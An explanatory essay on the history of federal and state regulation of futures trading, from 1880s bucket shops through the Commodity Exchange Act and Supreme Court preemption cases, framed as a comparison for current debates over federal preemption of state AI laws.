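# What federal-state fights over futures regulation suggest for AI preemption

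## Bucket shops, futures contracts and preemption explained

In the 1880s, American states began to outlaw businesses that took bets on market prices. Congress first regulated the trade in grain for future delivery in 1921, and state and federal authorities have disputed on and off since then who may police bets on prices and events. The products have changed from wagers on the price of wheat to contracts on football games, but each dispute has raised much the same question of who should regulate a new business that crosses state lines and resembles something the states already police. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and most of these disputes were about how far a particular federal statute preempted state laws on gambling and fraud.

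Bucket shops were the first businesses to raise the question. They took customers' bets on market prices without sending any order to an exchange. Hochfelder (2006), in *Where the Common People Could Speculate*, dates the earliest American ones to New York in 1877, when anyone could lease a ticker, a cheap printing telegraph that carried exchange prices. By the turn of the century, one Minneapolis chain had 100 offices between Boston and Spokane, and each state could close only those inside its borders.

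### Futures, hedging and margin

Bucket shops imitated the trade in futures contracts. A futures contract is a standardized agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA), the main federal statute on futures, does not define the term, but an IMF seminar paper lists three features that lawyers generally look for: the parties fix the price now, they complete the deal later, and they have some common way of paying cash instead of delivering the goods.

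Traders usually avoid delivery by offset, which means closing a contract with an opposite one. A trader who buys 1,000 bushels of December wheat at $1.00, and later sells 1,000 bushels of December wheat at $1.05, has nothing left to receive or deliver and makes $50. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal regulation of grain futures in 1923, it accepted that most sales for future delivery ended this way. Offset also makes a futures contract look much like a bet, since money changes hands based on the price and no wheat is delivered.

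According to the exchanges, hedging separates the two. In a 1922 case, the U.S. Supreme Court approved a description of hedging as the use of "counter contracts" by manufacturers and others who must commit themselves to purchases or sales in advance. For example, the owner of a grain elevator storing 1,000 bushels of wheat might sell futures on 1,000 bushels at $1.00 a bushel. If wheat drops to 90 cents, the stored grain loses $100 in value, but the owner can buy the futures back for $100 less than the sale price. If wheat rises, the gain on the grain offsets the loss on the futures. Real hedges are less precise because local grain prices and futures prices do not move exactly together. The other party to the futures contract is often a speculator, who has no wheat but accepts the price risk in the hope of profit.

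Both traders post margin, which in futures is a deposit against losses, not a down payment on the grain. The Congressional Research Service describes it as collateral, usually cash or certain securities.

### A ten-dollar bet on wheat

Suppose that around 1900 a customer thinks wheat will rise. He wants to "buy" 1,000 bushels at $1.00 each, a contract worth $1,000, and he puts up one cent a bushel, or $10. The Christie-Street Commission Company, a large midwestern bucket-shop chain, offered those terms and charged a commission of an eighth of a cent a bushel, here $1.25. A regular broker would commonly have required 10 percent of the price, or $100, but this example assumes the customer finds one who accepts $10 so that the two trades can be compared directly.

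On the exchange, the broker acts as the customer's agent and takes the order to the trading floor, where another trader agrees to sell. Suppose the seller is the elevator owner and wheat falls to 99 cents. The customer has lost one cent on each of 1,000 bushels, which uses up his $10 deposit, and he must deposit more or the broker will close the contract by selling. The elevator owner has gained $10 on the futures, which offsets a $10 fall in the value of the stored grain. The broker earns the commission whichever way the price goes. If wheat drops to 95 cents before the broker can sell, the customer owes $50 in total, $40 more than his deposit. On a modern exchange, a clearing organization acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, but the losing trader's money still goes to the winning trader.

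In the bucket shop, the customer sees the same prices on a similar blackboard. A clerk writes out a slip but sends no order to the exchange, and the shop takes the other side of the bet. The shop keeps the customer's $10 if wheat falls to 99 cents and owes him $10 if it rises to $1.01. The bet doesn't relieve any elevator owner of risk or help set the price of wheat.

Hochfelder calls the shop and its customers adversaries, and the thin margin explains why. With one cent at stake, any brief dip ended the bet, and proprietors could cause one. When many customers had bet that the same stock would rise, a proprietor would place sell orders on the real exchange, low enough to push the quoted price down for a moment, and then close out those customers' bets. Some shops posted prices several minutes late or turned away customers who won too often. A dishonest broker could also cheat a client, but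 a broker, unlike a bucket shop, did not need the client to lose.

The same $10 could instead buy event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* describes the usual form, in which a trader buys "Yes" or "No" on a question and may receive $1. At 40 cents each, $10 buys 25 "Yes" contracts. Another trader takes "No" at 60 cents each and puts up $15. Whoever is right collects the $25, less any fees. Because the "Yes" buyer has paid in full, the buyer cannot lose more than the $10, and a brief dip in the price cannot wipe out the position. If the price rises to 55 cents before the event, the buyer can also sell for a profit of $3.75.

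Where trading is active, a price of 40 cents roughly estimates a 40 percent chance that the event will happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), traders set that price by buying and selling, while in ordinary sports betting the gambling company controls the odds. By that measure, an event contract is more like a contract traded on an exchange, while a sportsbook is more like a bucket shop, which the magazine *Financial History* (2018) compared to a modern bookmaker.

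The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026) that a contract on the winner of a football game can be hard to distinguish, in economic terms, from a sportsbook bet on the same game. A sponsor or a bar near the stadium might, like the elevator owner, have income that depends on the outcome, but most people who buy the contract presumably do not. A product can therefore be built like a futures contract and used like a bet, and a regulator who looks only at its structure will classify it differently from one who looks at its use.

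### Why states claimed the subject

The states' claim rests on what courts call the police power, each state's general power to govern, which includes protecting public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and must rely on a specific one, such as its power over interstate commerce. Gambling and fraud have long been state matters.

Bucket shops gave the states both grounds for acting. In 1903 Ridgway Bowker, a sixty-year-old Philadelphia typesetter, opened an account with $150 after reading a newspaper advertisement. He kept adding money to protect his margin and lost $3,200, most of his retirement savings. Newspapers also reported a series of thefts by clerks who stole from their employers to cover their losses, including a Boston bookkeeper who took $44,000. During the 1880s most states banned trades in stocks and commodities in which the parties did not intend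 delivery. The test was a poor one because exchange traders seldom delivered either, and bucket shops evaded it by having customers sign slips that promised delivery.

The division of labor has lasted in sports betting. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that had kept most states from legalizing sports betting. Arnold & Porter's summary of the ruling says that Congress may regulate sports gambling directly, but each state is free to act where Congress has not. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia now allow sports betting in some form.

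### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute prevails over the state laws it displaces. The hard part is deciding which state laws a statute displaces. Courts ask what Congress intended and look first to the statute's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts preemption into a few kinds, which an imaginary federal statute on ladders can illustrate.

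Under express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. Suppose the Ladder Act forbids states to set their own rules on the strength of rungs. A state standard for rung strength would be invalid, but a state licensing requirement for ladder shops would probably survive. Small differences in wording matter. The Supreme Court has broadly interpreted clauses that displace state laws "related to" a subject, but has given a narrower reading to a railroad statute that displaces state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same matter.

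Field preemption does not require such a clause. If Congress says nothing about state law but has a federal agency license every ladder maker, approve every design and inspect every factory, a court may infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate ladders. Even a state rule identical to the federal one would then be void. In the leading case, *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court threw out several state-law claims against a grain warehouse because Congress had made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses "exclusive". Congress used the same word in 1974 for federal jurisdiction over futures. But detailed regulation is not enough by itself, and the Court has warned against inferring field preemption too quickly.

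Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, no one can obey both laws, as when federal law requires a warning label to be red and a state requires the same label to be yellow. In the second, a state law obstructs a federal plan. Suppose federal regulators let makers choose among three locking devices to learn which works best, and one state requires a particular device. A maker could obey both governments by fitting that device everywhere, but the state's rule would defeat the federal plan to compare all three. Courts call this obstacle preemption. It is the most flexible of the preemption categories because the outcome depends heavily on how a judge describes the federal plan.

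In doubtful cases, courts have often applied a presumption against preemption, assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless it made that purpose clear. If the Ladder Act barred state "ladder rules" but left it uncertain whether an injured roofer could still sue under state law, the presumption would favor the roofer. The Supreme Court has used the presumption inconsistently. In 2000 it declined to apply it to maritime commerce, which the federal government had long regulated. In 2009 it applied the presumption to drug labels despite a century of federal rules, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses. In disputes over event contracts, the two sides can therefore argue about whether the states' history of regulating gambling or the federal government's history of regulating futures should count.

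Congress can also decide how much room to leave the states. A federal rule that ladder rungs must hold 300 pounds is a ceiling if no state may demand more, and a floor if a state may demand 400 pounds but may not accept 250. Federal meat-inspection law sets a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, while the federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor by leaving in place state laws that protect consumers better.

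A savings clause keeps named kinds of state law in force. If the Ladder Act provided that nothing in it affects state laws against fraud, those laws would still apply to a shop that lied about a ladder's strength. Such clauses protect less than they seem to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly preempt an injured driver's suit. It then held that the suit was preempted by implication.

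Under *Murphy*, Congress can preempt state law only through rules for private parties. For example, Congress may give ladder makers a federal right to sell any ladder that meets a federal standard, and that right would override state laws that interfere with it. But Congress may not order state legislatures to stop passing ladder laws.

### Turning points, 1905 to 2026

- 1905: The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.*, sides with the Chicago exchange against a bucket-shop operator.
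- 1922: The Supreme Court strikes down a federal futures law that relied on a prohibitive tax. As a history by the CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, recounts, Congress replaces it four months later with the Grain Futures Act, which relies on the commerce power and bans grain futures trading outside federally designated exchanges.
- 1974: Congress creates the CFTC and gives it exclusive jurisdiction over futures.
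- 1978: After a wave of fraud, Congress lets state officials sue in federal court over violations of the CEA.
- 1982: Congress reopens off-exchange sales to state law.
- 1992: Congress lets the CFTC exempt swaps, which are privately negotiated contracts on prices or rates, and shields the exempted deals from state gambling and bucket-shop laws.
- 2000: Congress takes most swaps between large parties out of the CEA and keeps the shield.
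- 2010: The Dodd-Frank Act brings swaps under federal regulation, defines them broadly, and lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve gaming.
- 2025–26: Federally licensed exchanges list contracts on sports, state gambling regulators object, and the courts divide. Petitions are pending at the Supreme Court in December 2026.

AI companies also sell the same product in every state, often for uses that states already regulate. In 2025 and 2026, federal politicians tried to displace state AI laws before Congress had enacted any general AI statute. Futures regulation is a useful comparison because Congress has spent a century setting and revising the boundary between federal and state authority over futures, using most of the methods now proposed for AI.

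## How states and exchanges shut the bucket shops

Two inventions turned betting on prices into a national business. Edward Calahan invented the ticker in 1867, and Thomas Edison invented the quadruplex, which sent four messages at once over one telegraph wire, in 1873. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, began using the quadruplex in 1876 and leased its spare capacity as private lines. According to Hochfelder, bucket shops had spread from New York to Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Louis by early 1878. By 1886 Western Union's ticker subsidiary had about 2,200 machines across the country. A bucket shop could rent ticker service for $6 to $40 a week.

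The first customers were mostly young clerks from nearby banks and brokerages, who saw prices all day but could not afford to trade on them. The New York Stock Exchange required a minimum trade of 100 shares and a deposit of at least 10 percent, so a customer needed $500 to buy a $50 stock. Haight & Freese, a chain with about 70 branches on the eastern seaboard, accepted an order for ten shares of the same stock with a $15 deposit. If the price fell 3 percent, to $48.50, the customer lost the $15. By the mid-1880s the shops had reached smaller cities and the countryside, and several in uptown New York served only prosperous women, who expected gossip if they went to Wall Street. Some later customers didn't know they were betting. Charles Weiss of Boston lost more than $5,000 at Haight & Freese believing he was investing in stocks, and his widow sued in 1905 to recover it.

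Bucket shops in Boston, New York, St. Louis and Hoboken banned Jesse Livermore, later a celebrated speculator, because he won too often. Shop owners briefly pushed stock prices down so often that newspapers called any sudden dip a "bucket shop drive". This became harder after the 1890s, when exchanges expelled or suspended members who traded for bucket shops.

Even an honest shop could fail to pay if too many customers won at once. Most customers bet on rising prices, so a rising market was dangerous for the proprietor. The Public Grain and Stock Exchange, a Chicago chain with 120 branches, failed during a rising market in 1890. When a reporter asked the owner, Daniel Loring, why he had not taken advantage of the market, he replied, "I never speculate," though he had presumably been on the losing side of his customers' bets.

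### How large the business was

No one has a reliable count of the bucket shops, which often changed names and addresses and left no business records. Most of the surviving figures come from newspapers or from exchange officials who wanted the shops closed.

The best figures are probably those for individual chains. M. J. Sage, which specialized in cotton prices, had 200 branches in the South. Haight & Freese had between 10,000 and 20,000 accounts in 1905 and a daily volume of about 70,000 shares. For comparison, a *Wall Street Journal* writer estimated that only 60,000 people traded on the New York Stock Exchange in 1912. The number of accounts may differ from the number of people, and the years do not match, but Haight & Freese evidently had a large clientele for the time.

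Estimates of national totals are much less reliable. In 1889 the *New York Times* estimated that bucket-shop customers were betting on the equivalent of a million shares a day, about seven times the average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange in June 1888. Reaching that total would take about fourteen chains of Haight & Freese's later size. Merrill Teague, a muckraking journalist, claimed that the shops stole $100 million a year from people with little money. The larger offices of the big chains reportedly made between $100,000 and $500,000 a year each, so Teague's figure would require 200 such offices at the top of that range or 1,000 at the bottom.

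Hochfelder gives two versions of a figure from Abner Wright, president of the Chicago Board of Trade, the country's main grain exchange. In one, bucket shops took 80 percent of the speculative business that broadcast prices generated. In the other, the Board's commission business fell 80 percent over three years. Those are different quantities, and Wright was competing with the bucket shops. Prices for exchange memberships are firmer evidence that brokers expected to lose business. By 1888 a seat on the Board had fallen from $2,500 to $800 and one on the New York Stock Exchange from $34,000 to $18,000, although bucket shops may not have caused the whole decline.

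### From intent to deliver to bans by name

State legislatures first targeted the contracts. In 1874 Illinois made it a crime to contract for an option to buy or sell grain at a future time, and declared such contracts void as gambling. Illinois courts applied the statute to contracts that promised delivery on paper when both parties intended only to pay the difference in price. But a contract was valid if either party had dealt in good faith. A prosecutor therefore had to prove that neither party intended delivery, even though the signed contract promised it.

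The Illinois Supreme Court later acknowledged in *Soby v. People* that the statute had failed. The decision, which Judge Shiras (1903) quoted at length in *Christie Grain & Stock Co. v. Board of Trade of Chicago*, described offices in almost every sizable town that wrote contracts "legitimate upon their face" and never delivered anything. The legislature responded to these offices in 1887 with a statute that punished whoever kept them. It prohibited any office that permitted "pretended buying or selling" without intent to deliver, and a conviction no longer required proof that both parties had agreed to gamble. Keepers faced a fine of $200 to $500 for a first offense and six months in jail for a second. A landlord who knowingly allowed the business could also be fined.

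This was easier to enforce, but it reached well beyond bucket shops. Soby, who ran a commission house, argued that the firm behind him might have made matching trades on the Board of Trade. The court replied that such trades would not help him, because his own customers were still gambling on margin. By that reasoning, a broker who sent every order to the exchange could be convicted if his customers wanted only the price difference, as most did.

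The U.S. Constitution gave the exchanges little protection from such laws. In 1902 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Illinois ban on grain options, reasoning that a state may prohibit a whole line of business if it believes that milder measures cannot stop an admitted evil. Customers who lost money also had an incentive to claim that their own trades were illegal. One sued a Chicago broker, arguing that neither of them had expected delivery of the wheat, and in 1887 the Court rejected the claim because the customer's own conduct contradicted it. In 1909 a wealthy Georgia cotton planter made the same argument when he refused to pay his broker nearly $50,000.

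It is unclear how quickly other states followed Illinois. Hochfelder writes that nearly every state had outlawed bucket shops by the 1880s. Dewey (1905), in *Legislation Against Speculation and Gambling in the Forms of Trade*, recalled that only four states had statutes against these kinds of speculation in 1886. Dewey was a New York lawyer who published a treatise on the subject that year, so his count deserves weight. The two accounts may differ partly because some states relied on ordinary gambling law and partly because others passed statutes late in the decade.

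In 1889 North Carolina voided contracts for future delivery in which the parties did not intend delivery, and made it a crime to enter into them. In 1905 it banned opening an office to deal in such contracts, which the state's highest court described as running a bucket shop. The 1905 act also made several facts presumptive evidence of guilt, including a margin deposit and a board of fluctuating prices on the wall, both of which were also found in legitimate brokers' offices.

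A trial court fined a man named Gatewood $5 under the 1905 act after he posted prices and accepted a customer's order for 100 bales of cotton on a $50 deposit. The deposit was about 1.3 percent of the cotton's total price, at the contract price of 7.56 cents a pound and assuming standard 500-pound bales. Gatewood argued that the act denied him equal protection because it exempted manufacturers and wholesalers buying goods for their ordinary business. In *Gatewood v. North Carolina* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It accepted the state court's reading that the exemption protected only genuine purchases, which were legal for everyone anyway, and did not allow anyone to gamble. States could therefore ban bucket shops outright, but the Court did not decide whether the act's presumptions of guilt were constitutional, because the jury had separately found that Gatewood kept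 a prohibited office and nothing in the record showed that it had relied on the presumptions.

Other states adopted similar bans. The Maine Legislature's *Bucket Shops* (1907) defined the term and prohibited the business. New York's law took effect at the beginning of September 1908, and the next day the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Bucket Shops for New Law to Hit", which *How Bucket Shops Democratized Access to the Financial Markets* (2015) lists among its sources. The proprietors may have closed in advance or continued in secret. New York still has such a statute, and the $15 bet at Haight & Freese closely fits the version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026. It makes it a felony to keep a bucket shop, or to sell on margin a contract that ends automatically when the quoted price reaches a set figure, if no one intends a real purchase.

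Alabama's 1903 license tax covered both futures dealers and bucket shops. Brokers challenged the tax in *Ware & Leland v. Mobile County*, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1908. The Court held that contracts for future delivery of cotton were not interstate commerce if they did not require anyone to ship it across a state line. With no federal futures statute, states were free to tax the trade or ban much of it.

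Officials did not always enforce the laws against bucket shops. In 1893 a Brooklyn woman whose husband had lost money in one went to the district attorney, who told her that her husband should keep away from such places.

### The fight over price quotations

The exchanges had meanwhile tried to cut off the shops' supply of prices. A bucket shop could not operate without them, since customers would not bet on numbers the proprietor had made up. But Western Union, which earned a great deal from the shops, refused the Chicago Board of Trade's request in 1883 to stop serving them. Outsiders had to guess at the company's income from the shops because it would not separate them from brokers in its accounts. Estimates of the annual amount ranged from about $1.2 million in 1884, for ticker rentals alone, to $10 million in 1900.

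Judges were no more helpful at first. When the Board tried to remove the tickers of the Public Grain and Stock Exchange in 1883, Illinois judge Murray Tuley forbade it. He thought the Board was trying to suppress competition, not immorality. The slips promising delivery helped other shops win similar orders. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Board had to supply its continuous prices to everyone who wanted them, including bucket shops, or to no one.

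The Board tried the second option in 1890. Few bucket shops closed, since most could use other exchanges' prices or secretly get the Board's, while many of the Board's own members lost clients to rival exchanges. The Board gave up in July 1892. Earlier, Wright had used more direct methods. In August 1887 he threw two telegraph companies' equipment out of the building, and that December he had some suspicious cables in the basement cut with an axe, but they were the exchange's connections to the police and fire departments.

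The threat of competition finally changed the telegraph companies' position. In 1900 the Board canceled its contract with them and began building a telegraph network to link some two dozen exchanges. By the spring of 1901 the project was well advanced, and Western Union and its rival Postal Telegraph accepted the Board's terms. They agreed not to knowingly supply prices to bucket shops and to require every new subscriber to sign an application that the Board could investigate. The Christie Grain & Stock Company of Kansas City refused to sign but obtained the prices anyway.

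### *Board of Trade v. Christie*

The Board sued Christie in federal court for an order to stop the company from using the Board's prices. Christie's main defense was that the Board was itself a bucket shop under the Illinois statute of 1887. The company's head, C. C. Christie, later told a magazine that only about 1 percent of trades on the Board ended in delivery of grain. In 1903 a federal appeals court accepted the defense in an opinion by Shiras. It found that most of the Board's trades were essentially gambling and refused to help a plaintiff that was itself breaking the law. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in a companion case, and the U.S. Supreme Court took both.

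Holmes (1905) wrote for a majority of six in *Board of Trade of Chicago v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.* He accepted evidence that traders handed over no grain in at least three-quarters of the transactions in the grain pit, the part of the trading floor where members dealt with one another. They settled the price differences instead. Suppose A sells 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B at $1.00, B sells the same amount to C at $1.02, and C sells it to A at $1.01. If everyone delivered, the same warehouse receipt would travel from A to B to C and back to A. Instead, the clerks set off the trades against one another, so that A and C each pay $50 and B collects $100. Delivery would leave all three in the same position, so Holmes concluded that "set-off is in legal effect a delivery."

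Bucket-shop customers also settled by paying differences, so Holmes had to distinguish their trades from those on the Board. He separated an *understanding* that the parties would only ever pay the difference from an *expectation* that they would probably have a chance to offset their contracts. Under such an understanding no one has promised any wheat, but a seller who only expects to offset must still deliver unless an opposite contract cancels the obligation. Holmes had no doubt that the Board's members meant their contracts to be binding. He added that many of the contracts were hedges, which served a serious business purpose whether or not anyone delivered grain.

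Holmes also defended speculation itself. He wrote that when "competent men" try to forecast prices, they help even them out and provide for times of scarcity. He admitted that incompetent people imitate them and ruin themselves, but he thought outright prohibition was a crude and useless remedy. This part of the opinion rests more on assertion than evidence. Holmes did not estimate how much of the trading was competent, and he said the proportion of trades settled by offset did not show how many were serious.

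The rest of the opinion would have decided the case even if Holmes had been wrong about gambling. The Board had paid to collect the prices, and Holmes compared them to a trade secret. The Board could share them in confidence with many subscribers and still prevent an outsider from using prices obtained through someone's breach of contract. The prices would be protected even if they recorded illegal acts, just as crime statistics can be someone's property. The Board hadn't proved that the defendants ran bucket shops, beyond what their refusal to sign suggested, but they had no right to the prices either way. Holmes also rejected an antitrust objection, because the Board could have kept the prices entirely to itself. Three justices dissented without writing an opinion.

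The Court's ruling let an exchange cut off the bucket shops' prices but left their punishment to the states. *Trading in Dreams*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of a 2006 article by the historian Jonathan Levy, overstates the ruling when it credits the Court with shutting them down. The case did not involve federal preemption. Congress did not pass its first futures statute for another sixteen years, and Holmes was interpreting an Illinois statute alongside the charter that Illinois had granted the Board, which he expressly assumed the state still allowed to stand. He also addressed only contracts between members in the pit and declined to discuss the rights of the outside customers for whom they traded, so brokers still risked liability under state law. As late as 1925, a Missouri court fined a member of the Kansas City Board of Trade $1,000 for permitting pretended sales of farm products, and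 he appealed (*State v. Christopher*, 1927).

Levy's account helps explain why the decision mattered so much to the exchanges. Farmers objected that traders were selling abstractions that could move the price of real crops, and a federal bill that would have destroyed the trading pits narrowly failed in 1892. Levy connects Holmes's answer to the philosophy of his friend William James, who argued that thoughts could be as real as things if they had consequences. By this reasoning, contracts without deliveries were real trade because they affected farmers and millers. Levy notes that most of the futures markets that appeared in other countries in the same period did not survive.

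### The closures, and who benefited

The litigation had taken 25 years and 248 injunctions in 11 states, and it had cost the Board about $120,000. The Board's investigators had already helped a Chicago grand jury bring 281 indictments after 1896. After the ruling, the Board sent at least seven more investigators around the country between 1906 and 1915, some of whom posed as customers. In 1909 they exposed nine Western Union employees in Pittsburgh who had secretly supplied prices to bucket shops for five years. *Bucket Shops and Business Progressivism*, a business-history conference paper, describes how the exchanges also lobbied for the state bans of 1905 to 1910. The private and public campaigns depended on each other in these years, because state law made the business a crime and the exchanges could follow a chain of bucket shops across state lines and collect the evidence.

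In 1909 Congress banned bucket shops in the District of Columbia, where it acts as the local legislature, and the Justice Department used that law against large chains that had offices in Washington. The attorney general reported in 1910 that nearly every bucket shop in the country was out of business, but this was premature. In 1913 a New York Stock Exchange official, William Van Antwerp, estimated that one shop in Buffalo was handling 8,000 shares a day, compared with 11,000 for all the city's legitimate brokers combined. In 1915 he said that bucket shops were gone.

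The closures rid many customers of a dishonest counterparty, but they also removed the only cheap way to trade. In 1916 only 80 of the New York Stock Exchange's 600 brokers accepted orders for fewer than 100 shares. Many of the exchanges' defenders saw this as an advantage. The *Report of Governor Hughes' Committee on Speculation in Securities and Commodities* (1909), written by a panel of New York bankers, merchants and lawyers, proposed doubling the minimum deposit to 20 percent to discourage unqualified people. The panel also called a substantial part of the trading on the exchange "virtually gambling", so its objection to small speculators was partly about who was gambling.

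The loss of access was temporary. In April 1916 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of former bucket-shop customers had opened accounts with regular brokers, and some exchanges lowered their minimums. Hochfelder argues that the shops had taught ordinary people to trade on margin and that their closure helped create the small investor of the 1920s. Other historians give more credit to wartime Liberty Bonds and employee stock plans, and the timing fits all three explanations. Although regular brokers were more honest than the bucket shops, many of the new investors bought on margin and lost their savings in the crash of 1929.

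The exchanges gained more clearly, because after *Christie* they could decide who received their prices, and they used that power against firms that had been taking their customers. Holmes left open whether an exchange could also force everyone to deal through its members. In Hochfelder's account, exchange officials created the distinction between speculation and gambling to use against the bucket shops. He cites the historian Ann Fabian's *Card Sharps and Bucket Shops* among the works that point out how confused the attempts to draw it were. Their skepticism about the officials' motives is fair, but the distinction had some substance whoever promoted it, because the exchange's trades set prices that farmers and millers used and a bucket shop's bets did not.

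### Bucketing brokers and the Martin Act

Bucketing continued after the bucket shops closed. In the early 1920s some firms that looked like ordinary stockbrokers, and belonged to an exchange, took customers' orders and money without buying the shares. As with Loring's chain, this worked until prices rose and customers asked for their gains. In 1922 many brokerages on the Consolidated Stock Exchange, a smaller rival of the New York Stock Exchange, failed. Cutting off quotations did not work against such firms, because exchange members were entitled to receive them.

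By then New York had adopted a different kind of law, the Martin Act of 1921, which gave the state attorney general power to investigate suspected fraud in the sale of securities and commodities, to compel testimony, and to ask a court to stop the seller. The state had to show deception, but it did not have to decide whether a trade was a wager or whether anyone had expected delivery. New York courts later held that the attorney general could win a civil case without proving that the seller had intended to deceive. The legislature added criminal penalties in 1955. In 2002 Attorney General Eliot Spitzer used the act against Merrill Lynch, whose analysts had publicly recommended stocks that they disparaged in private emails.

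## How federal futures law went from sharing power with the states to excluding them

Congress began regulating futures with a tax. The Future Trading Act of August 1921 taxed grain sold for future delivery at 20 cents a bushel, but exempted sales on exchanges that the Secretary of Agriculture had approved as "contract markets". Wheat was selling for about $1.05 a bushel, so no trader could afford the tax, and an exchange that refused the federal conditions for approval would lose its business.

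Congress was responding to farmers, who blamed speculators for falling grain prices after the First World War. One condition of the law required exchanges to admit representatives of farmers' cooperatives, which planned to return the brokers' commissions to their own members. Eight members of the Chicago Board of Trade expected this to ruin the value of their memberships. They sued after the Board's directors refused to, for fear of antagonizing federal officials, and argued that general regulation of an Illinois exchange belonged to Illinois alone. Half a century later, the futures industry asked Congress to bar the states from regulating futures.

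In *Hill v. Wallace* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the eight challengers on the same day that it struck down a federal tax on child labor. It held that the 20-cent charge was a penalty for disobeying regulations, and that Congress could not justify it by calling it a tax. The Court also held that the power over interstate commerce did not support the law, because traders meeting in one room in Chicago were making local contracts. But it said Congress could regulate those contracts if it found, from evidence, that they directly obstructed or burdened interstate commerce.

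That September, Congress supplied the finding in the Grain Futures Act, which declared that manipulation of futures caused sudden price swings that burdened the interstate grain trade. The act kept most of the earlier regulations but replaced the tax on futures with a criminal prohibition. A separate 20-cent tax on grain options remained from the 1921 law until the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trusler v. Crooks* (1926).

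The Chicago Board sued over the new statute and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Olsen* (1923). Chief Justice Taft's opinion compared the grain market to the city's stockyards, which the Court had described as a "throat" through which livestock flowed from West to East. He reasoned that a local sale in such a place could obstruct that flow. The Board had argued that futures prices had no relation to the prices of actual grain. Taft thought this hardly consistent with the Board's own affidavits from economists, who said that futures trading stabilized those prices. *Olsen* established that Congress could regulate futures but left open whether the states could continue to do so.

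### The federal license

The 1922 Act worked mainly by licensing exchanges and making them supervise their traders. To get and keep a license, an exchange had to record every trade, keep the records for three years and open them to federal inspectors. It also had to stop its members from spreading misleading prices, manipulating the market or cornering the grain supply. If an exchange failed to do so, a panel of two cabinet secretaries and the attorney general could suspend its license for up to six months or revoke it. Anyone who traded grain futures off a licensed exchange committed a misdemeanor, unless they owned the grain or the land on which it would grow.

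Johnson (1976), in *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act*, describes these early laws as farm legislation not primarily meant to protect investors. Congress moved toward protecting customers in 1936, when it renamed the statute the Commodity Exchange Act and extended it to cotton, butter, eggs and some other farm products. The Act required brokers to register with the government and keep customers' money separate from their own. It also prohibited fraud and bucketing, and allowed regulators to limit how much speculators could trade.

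The 1936 Act also contained a savings clause, which provided that nothing in its two sections on fraud and prohibited trades would "impair any State law applicable to any transaction" that those sections described. A dishonest broker could therefore face both federal and state charges for the same trade. It was less clear what happened when a broker obeyed the federal rules but a state still considered the trade a bet.

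### State bans beside the federal license

The Supreme Court had already considered that situation under the 1922 Act. In 1924 the Uhlmann Grain Company, a member of several exchanges, opened an office in Carrollton, Missouri, a town of about 3,200 people. It attracted 40 to 50 local customers. The five largest were two farmers, two clothing merchants and an ice dealer, and four of the five traded 2.36 million bushels in nine months. The company sued one of them, A. P. Dickson, for $3,714.06 in commissions and advances. He answered that the trades were illegal gambling under Missouri's bucket-shop law.

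Unlike an ordinary bucket shop, Uhlmann made a matching contract on an exchange, usually one with a federal license, whenever a customer in Carrollton placed an order. It had apparently followed the federal rules, but the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for Dickson in *Dickson v. Uhlmann Grain Co.* (1933). Justice Brandeis treated each trade as two agreements. The company's contracts with other exchange members might be valid, but its agreement with Dickson was a local bet if neither of them intended the company to buy or sell grain for him. The trial judge had found that neither did, and customers had testified that the local manager assured them they would never have to receive or deliver any grain.

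The federal license did not help the company. Brandeis read the Grain Futures Act as prohibiting futures trades that failed to meet federal conditions, without making the others lawful. The Act, he wrote, "does not purport to validate any dealings." Congress had wanted to stop manipulation, and a Missouri ban on some futures trades would not make manipulation easier. Three justices disagreed with Brandeis about whether the Missouri law covered these trades, but none thought the federal statute had displaced it.

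Missouri had also prosecuted brokers who belonged to licensed exchanges. In 1925 one of its courts fined a member of the Kansas City and Chicago boards, both of which had federal designations (*State v. Christopher*). Brandeis cited the case for the rule that trading on such an exchange was no defense. In the same year as *Dickson*, a law professor named Taylor warned that statutes like Missouri's, if states enforced them, would "render speculation impossible, hedging illegal, and subject all brokers to criminal liability". *Preemption and the Commodity Exchange Act* (Van Wart, 1982) takes the same view of *Dickson*. But some states were already retreating. Brandeis listed six, from Oklahoma in 1917 to Arkansas and Georgia in 1929, that had passed laws upholding futures contracts made under an exchange's rules, though three still required the parties to contemplate or stipulate delivery.

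The second test came in 1947, after the savings clause had become law. A complainant named Rice asked the Illinois Commerce Commission to void the Chicago Board's rules on grain warehouses because they lacked the commission approval that Illinois law required. The Board argued that the CEA had displaced the Illinois law, and the federal government supported the Board.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Rice v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (1947) on the same day as *Santa Fe Elevator*, in which Rice had complained about the warehouses themselves. This time the Court let the state proceed. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress had declared the federal system exclusive for warehouses but not for futures. The Secretary of Agriculture did not approve the Board's warehouse rules, so a state could review them without contradicting a federal decision. Douglas also inferred from the savings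 clause that Congress had left other state laws alone if they did not conflict with the federal scheme. Because Illinois had not yet ordered the Board to do anything, he thought it was too early to look for a conflict.

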